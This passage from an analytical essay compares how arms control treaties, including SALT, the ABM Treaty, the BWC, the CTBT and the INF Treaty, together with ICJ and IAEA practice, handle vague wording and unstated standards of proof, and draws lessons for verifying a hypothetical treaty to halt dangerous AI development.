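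It also had a deadline. On 19 May Kissinger (1972) cabled Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, that Nixon wanted a final agreement within five days, and mentioned the definition of heavy missiles as one of the points still open. Nixon then met Brezhnev and, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, asked for a limit on the growth of missiles as well as silos, offering to put the missile limit in a statement of his own. Brezhnev objected to one-sided statements, asking, "What kind of an agreement would it be if it leads to interpretations?" He called the word "insignificant" very vague and suggested replacing it with a percentage. He seemed ready to apply the percentage to missiles too, but said he had to consult his colleagues.

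The limit on missiles was dropped during the consultation. In the signed documents, the parties agree not to increase silo dimensions by more than 10 to 15 percent, but the documents do not mention the size of the missile inside. The Americans resorted to the unilateral statement that Brezhnev had disliked, and Smith (1972) confirmed in *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation* that he would make it. In it, the United States said it would treat as heavy any ICBM with "a volume significantly greater than that of the largest light ICBM" in service, and that it assumed Moscow would take this into account. The Soviet delegation replied that it did not agree.

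Leaving the word undefined allowed the two leaders to agree on the freeze in time for the summit. It may also have saved the treaty on missile defences they signed the same day, because Washington had tied limits on defences to limits on offensive weapons.

In a transcript that FAS quotes, Brezhnev had insisted during the talks that "you cannot put large missiles into small holes", and Kissinger had answered that it was more complicated. Kissinger was proved right when Soviet engineers soon began testing the SS-19, which fitted into existing silos because it used the space better. Many in Congress were furious. Officials had never told them that Moscow accepted the American definition, but Kissinger had called the statement a "safeguard", and Koplow reports that many senators came away thinking the two sides had some understanding.

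President Ford's advisers discussed the missile on 5 March 1975. The minutes of the National Security Council (1975) show Kissinger telling the president that the Soviets were acting legally. James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, agreed, and said of unilateral statements that they "make you feel good, but not much else". He found it ironic that the United States would violate its own statement if it built a missile as big as the SS-19, while the Soviets could not violate a statement they had rejected. Kissinger pointed out that the planned American MX missile would be in the same class.

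Negotiators closed the gap in the SALT II treaty of 1979, which accepted the SS-19 as the heaviest permitted light missile. They also clarified the silo rule. An increase of 15 percent in "dimensions" could add 15 percent to a silo's volume if it applied to depth, 32 percent if it applied to width, or 52 percent if it applied to both. The SALT II text, in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, limits the growth in volume to 32 percent. The treaty never entered into force.

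Moscow chose this ambiguity and Washington tolerated it. Observers disagree about whether Washington had to. Critics such as Paul Nitze, who represented the Defense Department at the talks, thought Nixon and Kissinger cared more about having an agreement before the 1972 election than about its details. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* argues that the loose wording was deliberate, since it protected weapons that the Soviets were about to test. Brezhnev's willingness to discuss a percentage gives the critics some support, but his officials were unlikely to have let him give up a missile they were about to deploy. A definition that made the SS-19 heavy would probably have prevented agreement on Article II. The two sides might have agreed on a definition that made it light, as they did in 1979, but Moscow would have had to reveal the size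 of a secret missile and Nixon would have had to defend the result to Congress. So the vagueness helped Nixon with his own senators at least as much as with Brezhnev.

A government that signed a halt treaty with no standard of proof could try the same thing by announcing at the signing that it understood the treaty to require, say, clear and convincing evidence. The SS-19 case suggests that such a statement would mislead its own legislature and would not bind the other side.

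### The ABM Treaty and weapons nobody had built

The other agreement of May 1972 was the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles so that neither side could hope to survive a nuclear war. Each country could deploy these defences at two fixed land sites, later reduced to one. Article V banned developing, testing or deploying defences that were mobile or based at sea, in the air or in space.

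Missile defences at the time consisted of interceptor missiles, their launchers and radars. Engineers could already imagine lasers that would do the same job, though neither country was close to having one. The negotiators dealt with such weapons in a side text, Agreed Statement D, reproduced in FAS's *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). It provides that if defences "based on other physical principles" are created in the future, specific limits on them "would be subject to discussion" and then agreement between the parties.

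The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2, and for more than a decade almost nobody asked whether Article V already banned lasers in space or Statement D left them for later. The treaty attracted little attention until March 1983, when President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a missile shield, which critics called Star Wars. As the research advanced, the treaty's ban on testing got in its way. In October 1985 the administration adopted a "broad" interpretation of the treaty, which differed from the traditional one on a single kind of weapon.

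| Type of defence | Traditional reading | Broad reading of 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptors and radars, fixed on land | May test; may deploy at permitted sites | Same |
| Interceptors and radars, mobile or in space | May not develop, test or deploy | Same |
| Lasers and other new technology, fixed on land | May develop and test, but not deploy | Same |
| Lasers and other new technology, mobile or in space | May not develop, test or deploy | May develop and test, but not deploy |

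*ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987), a statement from the CIA's files, makes the textual argument for the broad reading. If the treaty's definition of an ABM system already covered future technology, the limits on deployment covered it too, and Statement D would add nothing. Lawyers try not to read a clause as pointless. Holmes and Weinrod (1987), in the Heritage Foundation paper *Weighing the Evidence*, likewise held that a close reading of the treaty and its record would justify the change to the broad reading. The traditional side could answer by citing the opening words of Statement D, which give its purpose as to "insure fulfillment of the obligation not to deploy" ABM systems outside the permitted sites and so seem to imply that the obligation already covered new technology.

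Most of the people who had negotiated the treaty supported the traditional reading. By Koplow's account, Nitze, who now worked for Reagan, was the only former member of the delegation to endorse the broad reading. Nixon and the Soviet government rejected it. The National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* also describes the treaty as banning futuristic defences, apart from research and development on land-based lasers. But supporters of the broad reading argued that the negotiating record showed the Americans repeatedly asking for a ban on future systems and the Soviets declining.

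Reagan claimed the right to use the broad reading but did not use it. In his directive on the subject (FAS, *NSDD 192*), he calls a broader interpretation "fully justified" but leaves SDI within its existing plan. Nitze (1985) had advised reassuring Congress and the allies in this way, because the programme needed their support. Officials began calling the broad reading the "legally correct interpretation", a label that also appears in State Department records, but the older, narrower reading still constrained them. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger complains in the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting* that engineers had to redesign one SDI test, originally an interception, to miss.

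The larger dispute was with the Senate. In March 1987 Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, testified that the Senate consents to the treaty as made, regardless of how officials explained it to senators. He later argued that those explanations bind a president only if the executive clearly intended them and the Senate generally understood and relied on them. Senator Sam Nunn replied that senators would have to attach a formal condition for every point they cared about, and that treaties "would sink under their own weight". Congress cut off money for any SDI test that was not on the list already announced.

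The dispute then spread to the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. In 1988 the Senate voted 72 to 27 to add a condition that no president could adopt a new interpretation of that treaty without the Senate's consent or a new law. Reagan ratified the treaty and afterwards wrote that he did not accept the condition. The following year, Koplow called the result an impasse. A later administration repudiated the broad reading of the ABM Treaty, as *SALT Treaties* records, and the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

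Statement D was a deliberate postponement, but only the broad reading's supporters believed that anyone had deliberately left space lasers out of Article V. On the traditional account, the treaty was hardly ambiguous on this point until a government needed it to be. The treaty would probably have survived without Statement D, since neither side had a laser to protect and both wanted to avoid an expensive race in defences. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) offers another explanation for the treaty's appeal, which is that the same limits served supporters who wanted disarmament, those who wanted a stable balance and those who wanted an advantage over Moscow. People can accept a clear rule for different reasons, so negotiators don't always need vague words when the parties disagree about a treaty's purpose.

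### Germs "of types and in quantities"

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germs and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no justification for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes, but it does not specify the types or quantities.

The drafters had good reasons for this. A company that makes anthrax vaccine has to grow anthrax, and how much it needs depends on the vaccine and how many people will get it. A fixed limit in grams would be too low for some laboratories and dangerously high for others, and a list of banned germs would miss any that scientists had yet to discover or make. The drafters covered all of them by banning germs according to their purpose. In the terms used in the lawyers' experiment on treaty wording, the rule is general about which germs it covers but vague about how much is too much.

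The convention also has no inspectors. Britain had proposed United Nations investigations of alleged attacks, but the Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory. Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, and his administration was willing to ban them without a way to check compliance. Johnson (2013) explains in *Arms Control and Disarmament Diplomacy* that both superpowers had concluded that the weapons were of little military use. A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the suspect may have a veto.

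In the Biological Weapons Convention, the parties got the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons, and nearly every state has now joined it. The Soviet Union violated it almost at once, building an enormous secret programme in the 1970s behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and no outsider could inspect the site. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992.

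In this case, Moscow benefited greatly from the lack of inspectors but little from the vague wording, because nobody could claim a peaceful justification for filling weapons with anthrax. The wording mattered more in 2001, when the *New York Times* reported that the Central Intelligence Agency had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. American officials called the work defensive and therefore legal, while some arms control specialists thought it broke the convention, and both sides could base their argument on the word "protective".

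Governments spent years negotiating an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected it in 2001. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on what arms control can teach people who want to limit AI, attributes the failure partly to ordinary politics, including disputes over trade secrets, defensive research and export controls. The technology made these disputes harder to resolve, because the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or weapons. According to Daley, the convention still has no standing verification system.

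Leaving the quantities vague was a sensible choice. The Soviets demanded that the convention have no inspectorate, and the British and Americans accepted this. If they had insisted on one in 1972, there would probably have been no convention. People still dispute whether the bargain was a good one. Defenders think that the ban made germ weapons shameful and gave other governments a legal basis for acting against them. Critics reply that the Soviet programme grew after Moscow signed, while Western governments had dismantled their own. The Soviets had worked on such weapons since the 1920s and might well have continued without a treaty, so the convention's main harm was probably false reassurance.

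The United States dealt with another vague ban in a more orderly way. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibits the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases". By 1970 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and most other countries thought this covered tear gas and herbicides, which American forces had used in Vietnam. Nixon's administration thought it did not. In December 1974 Fred Ikle, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the committee that the executive branch stood by its reading but would give up, as a matter of policy, the first use of these chemicals in war, with a few exceptions such as rescue missions and clearing plants around bases. He conceded that a later president could legally reverse the policy, but said the political consequences would be extremely grave. This agreement on what the armed forces would do was enough for the Senate to approve the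 Protocol unanimously six days later, though the two sides never agreed on what its words meant. Koplow found in 1989 that American practice had remained within Ikle's limits.

### What is a nuclear explosion?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not define an explosion. Weapons laboratories carry out experiments that come close to one. They use ordinary explosives to compress plutonium, and the nuclear powers regard the experiment as legal if the plutonium never reaches a self-sustaining chain reaction. With slightly more plutonium or pressure, a chain reaction starts and may release only as much energy as a few pounds of TNT.

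During the negotiations the five recognised nuclear powers wanted to keep the right to small tests, but disagreed about how small. The Americans would have been content with an allowance of a few pounds, while the French wanted one of a hundred tons or more. Countries without nuclear weapons objected that a treaty with any such allowance would not be comprehensive. In August 1995 France and the United States both came out for a ban with no allowance, and the others followed. Johnson argues that this "zero-yield" decision was possible because the five were so divided over the threshold and American agencies were divided among themselves. Scientists and campaigners could then push for an option that none of the five had started with.

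The negotiators did not define zero. The Clinton administration later told the Senate that a technical definition of a nuclear explosion had seemed unnecessary and would probably have caused problems. The negotiators would have had to list which experiments were allowed, and so discuss what each country did in its laboratories.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has 187 signatories and a worldwide network of monitoring stations, but it has never entered into force. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, China has not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. None of the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty has openly carried out a nuclear test since 1996.

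Disputes over very small tests have continued anyway. In 2009 members of a congressional commission who opposed the treaty complained that it did not define what it banned, and that Russia and possibly China were apparently carrying out low-yield tests. In 2019 the head of American military intelligence said Russia was probably not keeping to the zero-yield standard. Russia denied this. In October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, but his energy secretary then said the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosion. In February 2026 American officials accused China of a secret test on 22 June 2020 and of preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. China rejected the charge. The treaty's monitoring organisation had recorded two very small seismic events on the day of the alleged test, but said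 they were too weak for it to determine the cause from its data alone.

Critics of the treaty blame all this on its failure to define "explosion". Its defenders reply that Russian officials have publicly accepted that the ban covers every yield, so the word is clear enough to everyone who matters. The accusation against China supports the defenders, because a blast of several hundred tons would be an explosion under any reading. That dispute is about what happened underground in 2020, which a definition could not settle. A definition would help with experiments that yield a few pounds, but seismic stations would not detect those.

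All five nuclear powers chose this ambiguity. Without it, the treaty would probably have failed, or at least come much later, because the five could not agree on a threshold and the other states would not have accepted one. A written definition of zero might have been possible, but only if the laboratories had been willing to discuss their secrets.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to banning all nuclear tests, but they could not agree on how many inspections to allow. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the Americans asked for seven.

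Each number reflected, as Daley puts it, a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from science. More inspections would give Washington more confidence that Moscow was not cheating, but Moscow saw each one as a chance for espionage. Opponents and supporters of a ban also disagreed about how well a cheat could muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but nobody knew how practical it was. Opponents assumed the conditions that best suited a cheat, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to carry out the test and hide every other sign of it.

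The two sides gave up on a complete ban. In August they signed a treaty with Britain that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect explosions without entering each other's territory. It did not ban underground tests. Fallout, which had alarmed the public, declined sharply, but the arms race continued, with well over a thousand further tests underground. Johnson considers the treaty more of a setback than a victory for campaigners and many non-aligned governments, who had wanted to end all testing.

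Some historians regard 1963 as a lost opportunity. Khrushchev believed, from conversations with American delegates, that Washington would accept three or so inspections, and he felt cheated when it asked for seven, although the Americans had already come down from about twenty. On this view, the two governments were only four inspections apart and could have compromised. Others doubt it, because the parties had not agreed on how large an area inspectors could search or who would choose the sites, many senators opposed going even as low as seven inspections, and Khrushchev faced critics in Moscow and Beijing who disliked letting in any inspectors.

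The Americans and Soviets could perhaps have signed a treaty that called for "an adequate number of inspections", but the Americans would have asked for a fourth inspection within the year and the Soviets would have refused it. Inspections were to be routine, so the two sides could not have put off the argument for long. A vague standard of proof in a halt treaty would be easier to sign, because the parties might not have to apply it for years.

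The 1963 treaty does contain some vague wording. It bans underground explosions that cause radioactive debris "to be present" outside the testing country's borders, but sets no threshold for how much debris counts. Several American and Soviet tests leaked, and each side complained about the other's leaks, but both kept testing. They tolerated the ambiguity because neither wanted to give up the treaty over a trace of fallout. If they had been as tolerant of underground cheating, the number of inspections would have mattered less.

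### The INF Treaty and one cruise missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, is precise. It banned all ground-launched missiles, nuclear or not, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By Koplow's figures, it required the Soviet Union to dismantle 1,836 missiles and the United States 859. It defines a cruise missile's range as the greatest distance the missile can fly in its standard design before its fuel runs out.

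In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia replied that the missile had a range of 480 kilometres, just under the 500-kilometre limit. The two governments disagreed about how far the missile could fly, not about what the limit meant or what Russia would have to do if the missile exceeded it.

The treaty allowed missiles meant for ships or aircraft to be tested from a fixed launcher on land, at any range. In 2018, American intelligence officials said that Russia had first tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher to less than 500. Each flight could look legal by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range. The Americans did not publish the tracking data that would have proved this, because doing so would have shown Moscow how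 they watched its test sites.

In January 2019 Russian officers invited foreign military attachés to see the missile's launch tube and a chart of its dimensions. American and other NATO officials declined to attend, because nobody can tell a missile's range by looking at its launch tube. Russia made its own accusations, chiefly that American missile defence launchers in Romania could also fire banned cruise missiles. NATO governments backed the American finding, Russia continued to deny it, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019.

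In 2025, Ukraine said that Russia had begun firing the 9M729 at its territory in large numbers. A Ukrainian official told Reuters that one of the missiles had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. If that is right, it settles the dispute over the missile's range, but the treaty had ended six years earlier.

Such a precise treaty didn't prevent this because a precise duty defines what counts as a breach, but not how to establish that one has occurred. A driver who knows the speed limit is 55 can still dispute a police officer's radar reading, and a court can settle the matter because it has calibration rules, a standard of proof and a judge. The INF Treaty had none of these for the range of a new missile. Its inspections ended in 2001, after thirteen years, because their purpose was to confirm that the old missiles were gone and that the factories had stopped making them. Its dispute commission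 could act only if both governments agreed.

The drafters seem to have tolerated this gap without bargaining over it. They were thinking about existing missiles, which soldiers could count and destroy. Adding a rule on evidence might not have prevented the treaty, since Johnson observes that once the leaders had committed themselves, their officials stopped treating verification problems as reasons to refuse and began trying to solve them. Agreeing on an outside judge would have been much harder, because neither superpower had ever accepted one for its nuclear weapons.

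It is less clear whether better rules would have saved the treaty in 2019. President Putin had complained since 2007 that it bound Russia while China and other neighbours built the missiles it banned, and some analysts conclude he would have abandoned it under any rules. Others think the United States gave up too soon and should have offered inspections of the launchers in Romania in exchange for a proper examination of the 9M729.

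A limit on AI training can be as precise as 500 kilometres and still have the same problem. Daley considers a US-Chinese agreement that would require each side to declare any training run above a set amount of computation. The number would be clear, but the parties would still have to decide how large an undeclared run the monitors must be able to catch, how likely they must be to catch it, and how to count a run that a company has split between several sites. If they left those questions open, Washington could accuse Beijing of exceeding the number and Beijing could deny it, with both citing the same clause.

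## What happens when a treaty does not say how much proof is needed?

When a treaty leaves out the standard of proof, the people who apply it have to supply one. Judges do this at the International Court of Justice, and a board of 35 governments does it at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under Security Council Resolution 1441 on Iraq, each government decided for itself. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, one complaining government could act on its own belief.

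### Judges who choose their own standard

The International Court of Justice decides legal disputes between states that have agreed to let it. Its Statute has articles on witnesses, experts and documents but none on how strong the evidence must be. According to *Consistency in the ICJ’s Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022), the judges therefore have an inherent power to choose the standard, and they have used it very flexibly. They also come from different legal traditions. English and American lawyers learn a set of named standards ranked by strictness, while judges in much of continental Europe ask whether the evidence has convinced them.

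In its first case, the International Court of Justice rejected one British charge against Albania for lack of proof and upheld another on indirect evidence. Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel in October 1946, and more than forty sailors died. Britain argued that Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. In 1949 the judges ruled that so grave a charge needed more certainty than the British evidence provided. But they accepted that Albania must have known about the mines and had failed to warn anyone. Albania kept a close watch on that coast, and experts concluded that its lookouts would have noticed a minelaying operation. The Court let Britain rely on such inferences because Albania controlled the place where any direct evidence would have been, but it required that the inferences leave "no room for reasonable doubt".

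In 1986 the International Court of Justice decided Nicaragua's case against the United States without stating a standard of proof. The United States had mined Nicaraguan harbours and supported the Contra rebels. The judges called the evidence "insufficient" on some points, including the claim that the Contras depended completely on American aid and the American claim that Nicaragua's government was responsible for arms reaching rebels in El Salvador. The United States, which lost on most of the main issues, had already withdrawn from the case, and it later vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply with the judgment.

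In 2003 a British judge, Rosalyn Higgins, objected to the International Court of Justice's habit of not stating how much proof it requires. Iran had sued over American attacks on its oil platforms in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988. The United States said it had acted in self-defence after a missile hit the tanker *Sea Isle City* and a mine damaged the warship USS *Samuel B. Roberts*. The Court held that the United States had to prove that Iran had attacked it, but did not say how strong the proof had to be. It found the evidence on the missile insufficient and the evidence on the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive".

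Higgins (2003) argued in *Separate Opinion of Judge Higgins* that the evidence on the mine was weighty by any test. Other mines moored in the same area had serial numbers matching those of Iranian mines, including some found aboard an Iranian vessel. The Court gave this evidence one paragraph, after giving the missile fifteen. "But by which criteria is sufficiency/insufficiency being tested?" she asked. She had voted with the majority on the outcome and took no position on whether its factual conclusions were right, but she objected that governments appearing before the Court could not tell what would satisfy it. She thought the judges had mainly wanted to stay free to weigh the evidence in each case. The case lasted eleven years, and both governments' claims failed.

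The Court was more explicit in the Bosnian genocide case, which began in 1993. Bosnia argued that the balance of probabilities should apply because it was alleging a breach of a treaty, not a crime. Serbia wanted proof that left no room for reasonable doubt. The International Court of Justice (2007) required evidence that was "fully conclusive" for charges of exceptional gravity, such as committing genocide. It required a high level of certainty, appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation, for breaches of the duties to prevent and punish genocide. It found that Serbia had not committed genocide but had failed to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica. The parties learned which standard applied only after fourteen years of argument, when they could no longer add evidence.

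Bosnia also had trouble getting evidence. Serbia had blacked out parts of the records of its Supreme Defence Council, citing military secrecy. Bosnia asked the Court to obtain full copies, and argued that Serbia should have to disprove some of the allegations because it was withholding documents. The Court did not request the copies, and pointed out that Bosnia had plenty of other material, mostly from the criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A panel investigating an AI model might have no other evidence to use if the developer held all the training records.

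The standard of proof was therefore settled by the time the Court decided The Gambia's case against Myanmar over the persecution of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. On 19 November 2026 the judges found by 9 votes to 6 that Myanmar had committed genocide. It was the first time the Court had found a state guilty of genocide (Milanovic, *Gambia v. Myanmar*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The majority repeated that the evidence must be fully conclusive and kept the rule that judges may infer an intent to destroy a group only if no other inference is reasonable. The six dissenters accused the majority of handling the evidence much more flexibly than in earlier cases. According to *The Only Reasonable Inference* (Klamberg, 2026), the judges agreed on the test but disagreed about which inferences the evidence permitted.

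A stated standard makes disagreement easier to follow, though it evidently does not always prevent it. The dissenters could identify the rule they thought the majority had bent. Investigators also know what to aim for, whereas those who have to guess what a later judge will require may stop collecting evidence too soon. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026), Milanovic notes that the Court was somewhat cautious about the findings of a United Nations mission because the mission had applied the lower standard of reasonable grounds. The Court gave considerable weight to another UN body that had collected evidence with the criminal standard in mind.

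### When a graver danger is harder to prove

The one point of general agreement Higgins found in the Court's earlier cases was that a graver charge requires more confidence in the evidence. Bills's doctoral thesis on the Court's practice likewise contrasts the "conclusive" or "fully conclusive" proof the Court requires for grave allegations with its flexible approach elsewhere. Opinio Juris' *From Fact-Finding to Fact-Proving at the ICJ* (2026), written before the Myanmar judgment, argued that the structure of these rules makes findings of genocide rare.

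If an AI panel with no standard of its own borrowed this one, it would need more proof to restrain a model that could kill millions than to restrain one that helped with petty fraud. The rule makes sense for accusations about the past. By the time judges rule on a genocide, they can no longer save the victims, and they worry about condemning an innocent state. Under the formula in the first section, the probability of danger that justifies a halt rises with the harm a needless halt would do and falls with the harm of missing a real danger. A more serious accusation raises the threshold because a false alarm would do more harm, while a more serious danger lowers it. If missing the danger would be 99 times as bad as halting needlessly, a government should want to stop at a probability of 1 percent. A panel that followed the Court might wait for 95 percent because the catastrophe would be so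 serious.

Supporters of a halt could reply that calling a model dangerous does not accuse a government of anything. That answer is good if the government itself reported the model, but weaker if it hid the training run, because a finding of danger would also imply that the government had cheated. Any government facing a halt could also argue that closing down its most important industry is serious enough to require conclusive proof.

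Courts use lower thresholds when they are trying to prevent harm. In the Bosnian case, the judges held that the duty to prevent genocide begins when a state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk. In January 2020, about ten weeks after The Gambia sued and almost seven years before the final judgment, the Court unanimously ordered Myanmar to protect the Rohingya while the case continued. To issue that order, the judges needed to find only that the rights The Gambia claimed were plausible and that there was a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm.

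English child protection law combines a low threshold for predicted harm with the ordinary civil standard of proof for the facts behind the prediction. A court may place a child in care if the child is "likely" to suffer significant harm, which judges read as a real possibility that nobody could sensibly ignore. The local authority must prove the underlying facts on the balance of probabilities. In 2008 the country's highest court ruled that this standard does not rise with the seriousness of the allegation or the consequences.

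The wording of the condition therefore matters as much as the standard of proof. Suppose again that the Inspection Panel puts the chance that a model can design its own successor at 60 percent. If the treaty's condition is that the model *can* do this, the evidence is not fully conclusive. If the condition is a *serious risk* that it can, the same tests might prove the condition conclusively. The parties would then argue about how large a risk has to be to count as serious.

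### The IAEA and Iran

IAEA inspectors check that states without nuclear weapons are not diverting material from civilian plants to bombs. Under Article XII.C of the agency's Statute, its Board of Governors must call on a state to remedy "any non-compliance which it finds to have occurred" and must report the non-compliance to the Security Council. The clause does not define non-compliance, and it sets no standard of proof or deadline.

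The agency's standard safeguards agreement (Article 19 in Iran's version) also lets the Board report a state if it finds that inspectors are "not able to verify" that all the material has stayed out of weapons. The Board does not have to prove that anyone took the material, so doubt counts against the inspected state. But the Board "may" report the state rather than being required to, and it must give the state every reasonable opportunity to offer reassurance. Most Board decisions need a simple majority, and no member has a veto. In practice, the standard of proof is whatever persuades enough governments to vote yes, and they consider the consequences as well as the evidence.

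In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed two secret nuclear sites, at Natanz and Arak. By November 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency, had reported that Iran had concealed uranium enrichment and other work for many years, in breach of its safeguards agreement, but that there was no evidence so far of a weapons programme. The United States wanted a formal finding of non-compliance. Britain, France and Germany had just persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment and did not want to lose the deal. The agency's Board agreed on a resolution that deplored Iran's "failures and breaches" but left out the term "non-compliance", which would have obliged the Board to report Iran to the Security Council.

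Iran resumed converting uranium in August 2005. On 24 September the IAEA Board found it in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. The finding rested on breaches that ElBaradei had already detailed in his report of November 2003, 22 months earlier. In February 2006 the Board voted 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, and this time Russia and China voted in favour.

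Diplomacy caused that delay, since almost nobody on the Board doubted the facts. A written standard of proof would have made postponement more awkward, because the Europeans would have had to explain why a detailed report of breaches did not meet it. With no such standard, they could deplore the breaches without classifying them. But even a written standard would not have made them vote for a finding they thought would wreck their talks.

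The Board has not been consistent in other cases either. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to nearly weapons grade. The Board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance. In 2011 the agency concluded that a building in Syria, which Israel had bombed in 2007, was "very likely" a nuclear reactor. On that basis, the Board found Syria in non-compliance by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions, but it did not establish that "very likely" would be enough in future cases. Russia and China voted against, and the Security Council took no action.

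The next dispute with Iran lasted longer. From 2019 inspectors found traces of uranium at places Iran had not declared, and the Board passed five resolutions between June 2020 and November 2024 urging it to cooperate. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, according to UN Geneva's *Atomic watchdog says Iran not complying* (2025). The resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), uses both routes. It treats Iran's failure to cooperate as non-compliance and separately finds that the agency cannot verify that nothing was diverted. It does not claim that Iran had diverted uranium or was building a bomb, which would have been much harder to prove. It puts off the report to the Security Council.

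Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States later joined in. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. In November the Board passed a resolution urging Iran to account for its enriched uranium, and Iran responded by cancelling an agreement on resuming inspections (Davenport, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, 2025). The Board criticised Iran again in June 2026. On 9 September, more than seven years after the first questions about the traces, it voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Council. Russia, China and Iran said the referral "lacks a legal basis" (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). The Association expected no action from the Council because Russia and China have vetoes.

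The war also exposed a weakness in Article 19's rule for cases where inspectors cannot verify compliance. The rule makes no exception for a state whose enemies have bombed the sites inspectors want to see. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026) quotes Iran's ambassador as saying that the air strikes had made safe access "materially impossible". Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman who blamed the alleged non-compliance on the American and Israeli attacks. The attacks do not explain the uranium traces, which Iran had failed to account for since 2019. But governments may accept that inspectors cannot verify something and still refuse to blame the inspected state.

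### Resolution 1441 and the evidence on Iraq

In Resolution 1441, the UN Security Council warned Iraq in November 2002 that it had a final chance to disarm, but left open whether the Council had to decide again before anyone used force. The Council was the obvious body to judge whether Iraq had complied, because it had acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which gives it authority to determine that a breach of the peace has occurred (Kirgis, 2002, *Security Council Resolution 1441 on Iraq's Final Opportunity to Comply*). But the resolution provided only that further failures by Iraq would go to the Council "for assessment".

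The resolution was also unclear about what would count as a further "material breach" by Iraq. It referred to false statements or omissions in Iraq's weapons declaration "and" failure to cooperate, which could mean that both were necessary or that either was enough. On 7 December 2002, the day Iraq handed over the declaration of about 12,000 pages, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Whether False Statements or Omissions in Iraq’s Weapons of Mass Destruction Declaration* (2002) concluded that false statements or omissions would be a breach by themselves. American lawyers had settled on a reading that favoured their government before it could have studied the declaration.

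All fifteen Council members had voted for the resolution, including Syria. The American ambassador assured them that it contained no "hidden triggers", but added that it did not stop any state from defending itself if the Council failed to act. France, Russia and China issued a statement saying that the resolution ruled out any automatic use of force. France or Russia would probably have vetoed a text that openly authorised war, and the United States would have vetoed one that openly required a second vote. The resolution's silence about who would decide, and on what evidence, therefore seems to have won votes. Brookings' *U.N.'s Iraq Vote Sets Stage for More Friction* predicted that if Iraq repeated that it had no banned weapons, Washington and London would treat this as grounds for war and others on the Council would disagree.

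UN inspectors under Hans Blix returned to Iraq that November. Iraq said it had produced about 8,500 litres of anthrax and destroyed it in 1991. Blix told the Council in January 2003 that he had seen no convincing evidence of the destruction. In February he warned against concluding that weapons existed just because they were unaccounted for. The American government thought Iraq had to prove it had disarmed, so it counted the gap in Iraq's records as a breach. The French government wanted inspections to continue until they found something definite. Both governments could quote Blix, and the resolution did not specify how much evidence was enough or what to do when there was too little.

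The United States, Britain and Spain proposed another resolution declaring that Iraq had missed its final chance. They withdrew it on 17 March 2003, when they could not get it through the Council, and invaded three days later. Investigators later found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

The British government ended up relying on the prime minister's opinion as proof that Iraq was in breach. The attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, advised on 7 March 2003 that if Britain went to war without another UN resolution, it would need "hard evidence" that Iraq was failing to comply. A week later his office asked the prime minister, Tony Blair, to confirm that Iraq had committed further material breaches. Blair's office replied the next day that this was his view, but did not set out the evidence for it. In 2016 a public inquiry under Sir John Chilcot concluded that it was unclear what specific grounds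 Blair had relied on.

### A trigger that needs only a belief

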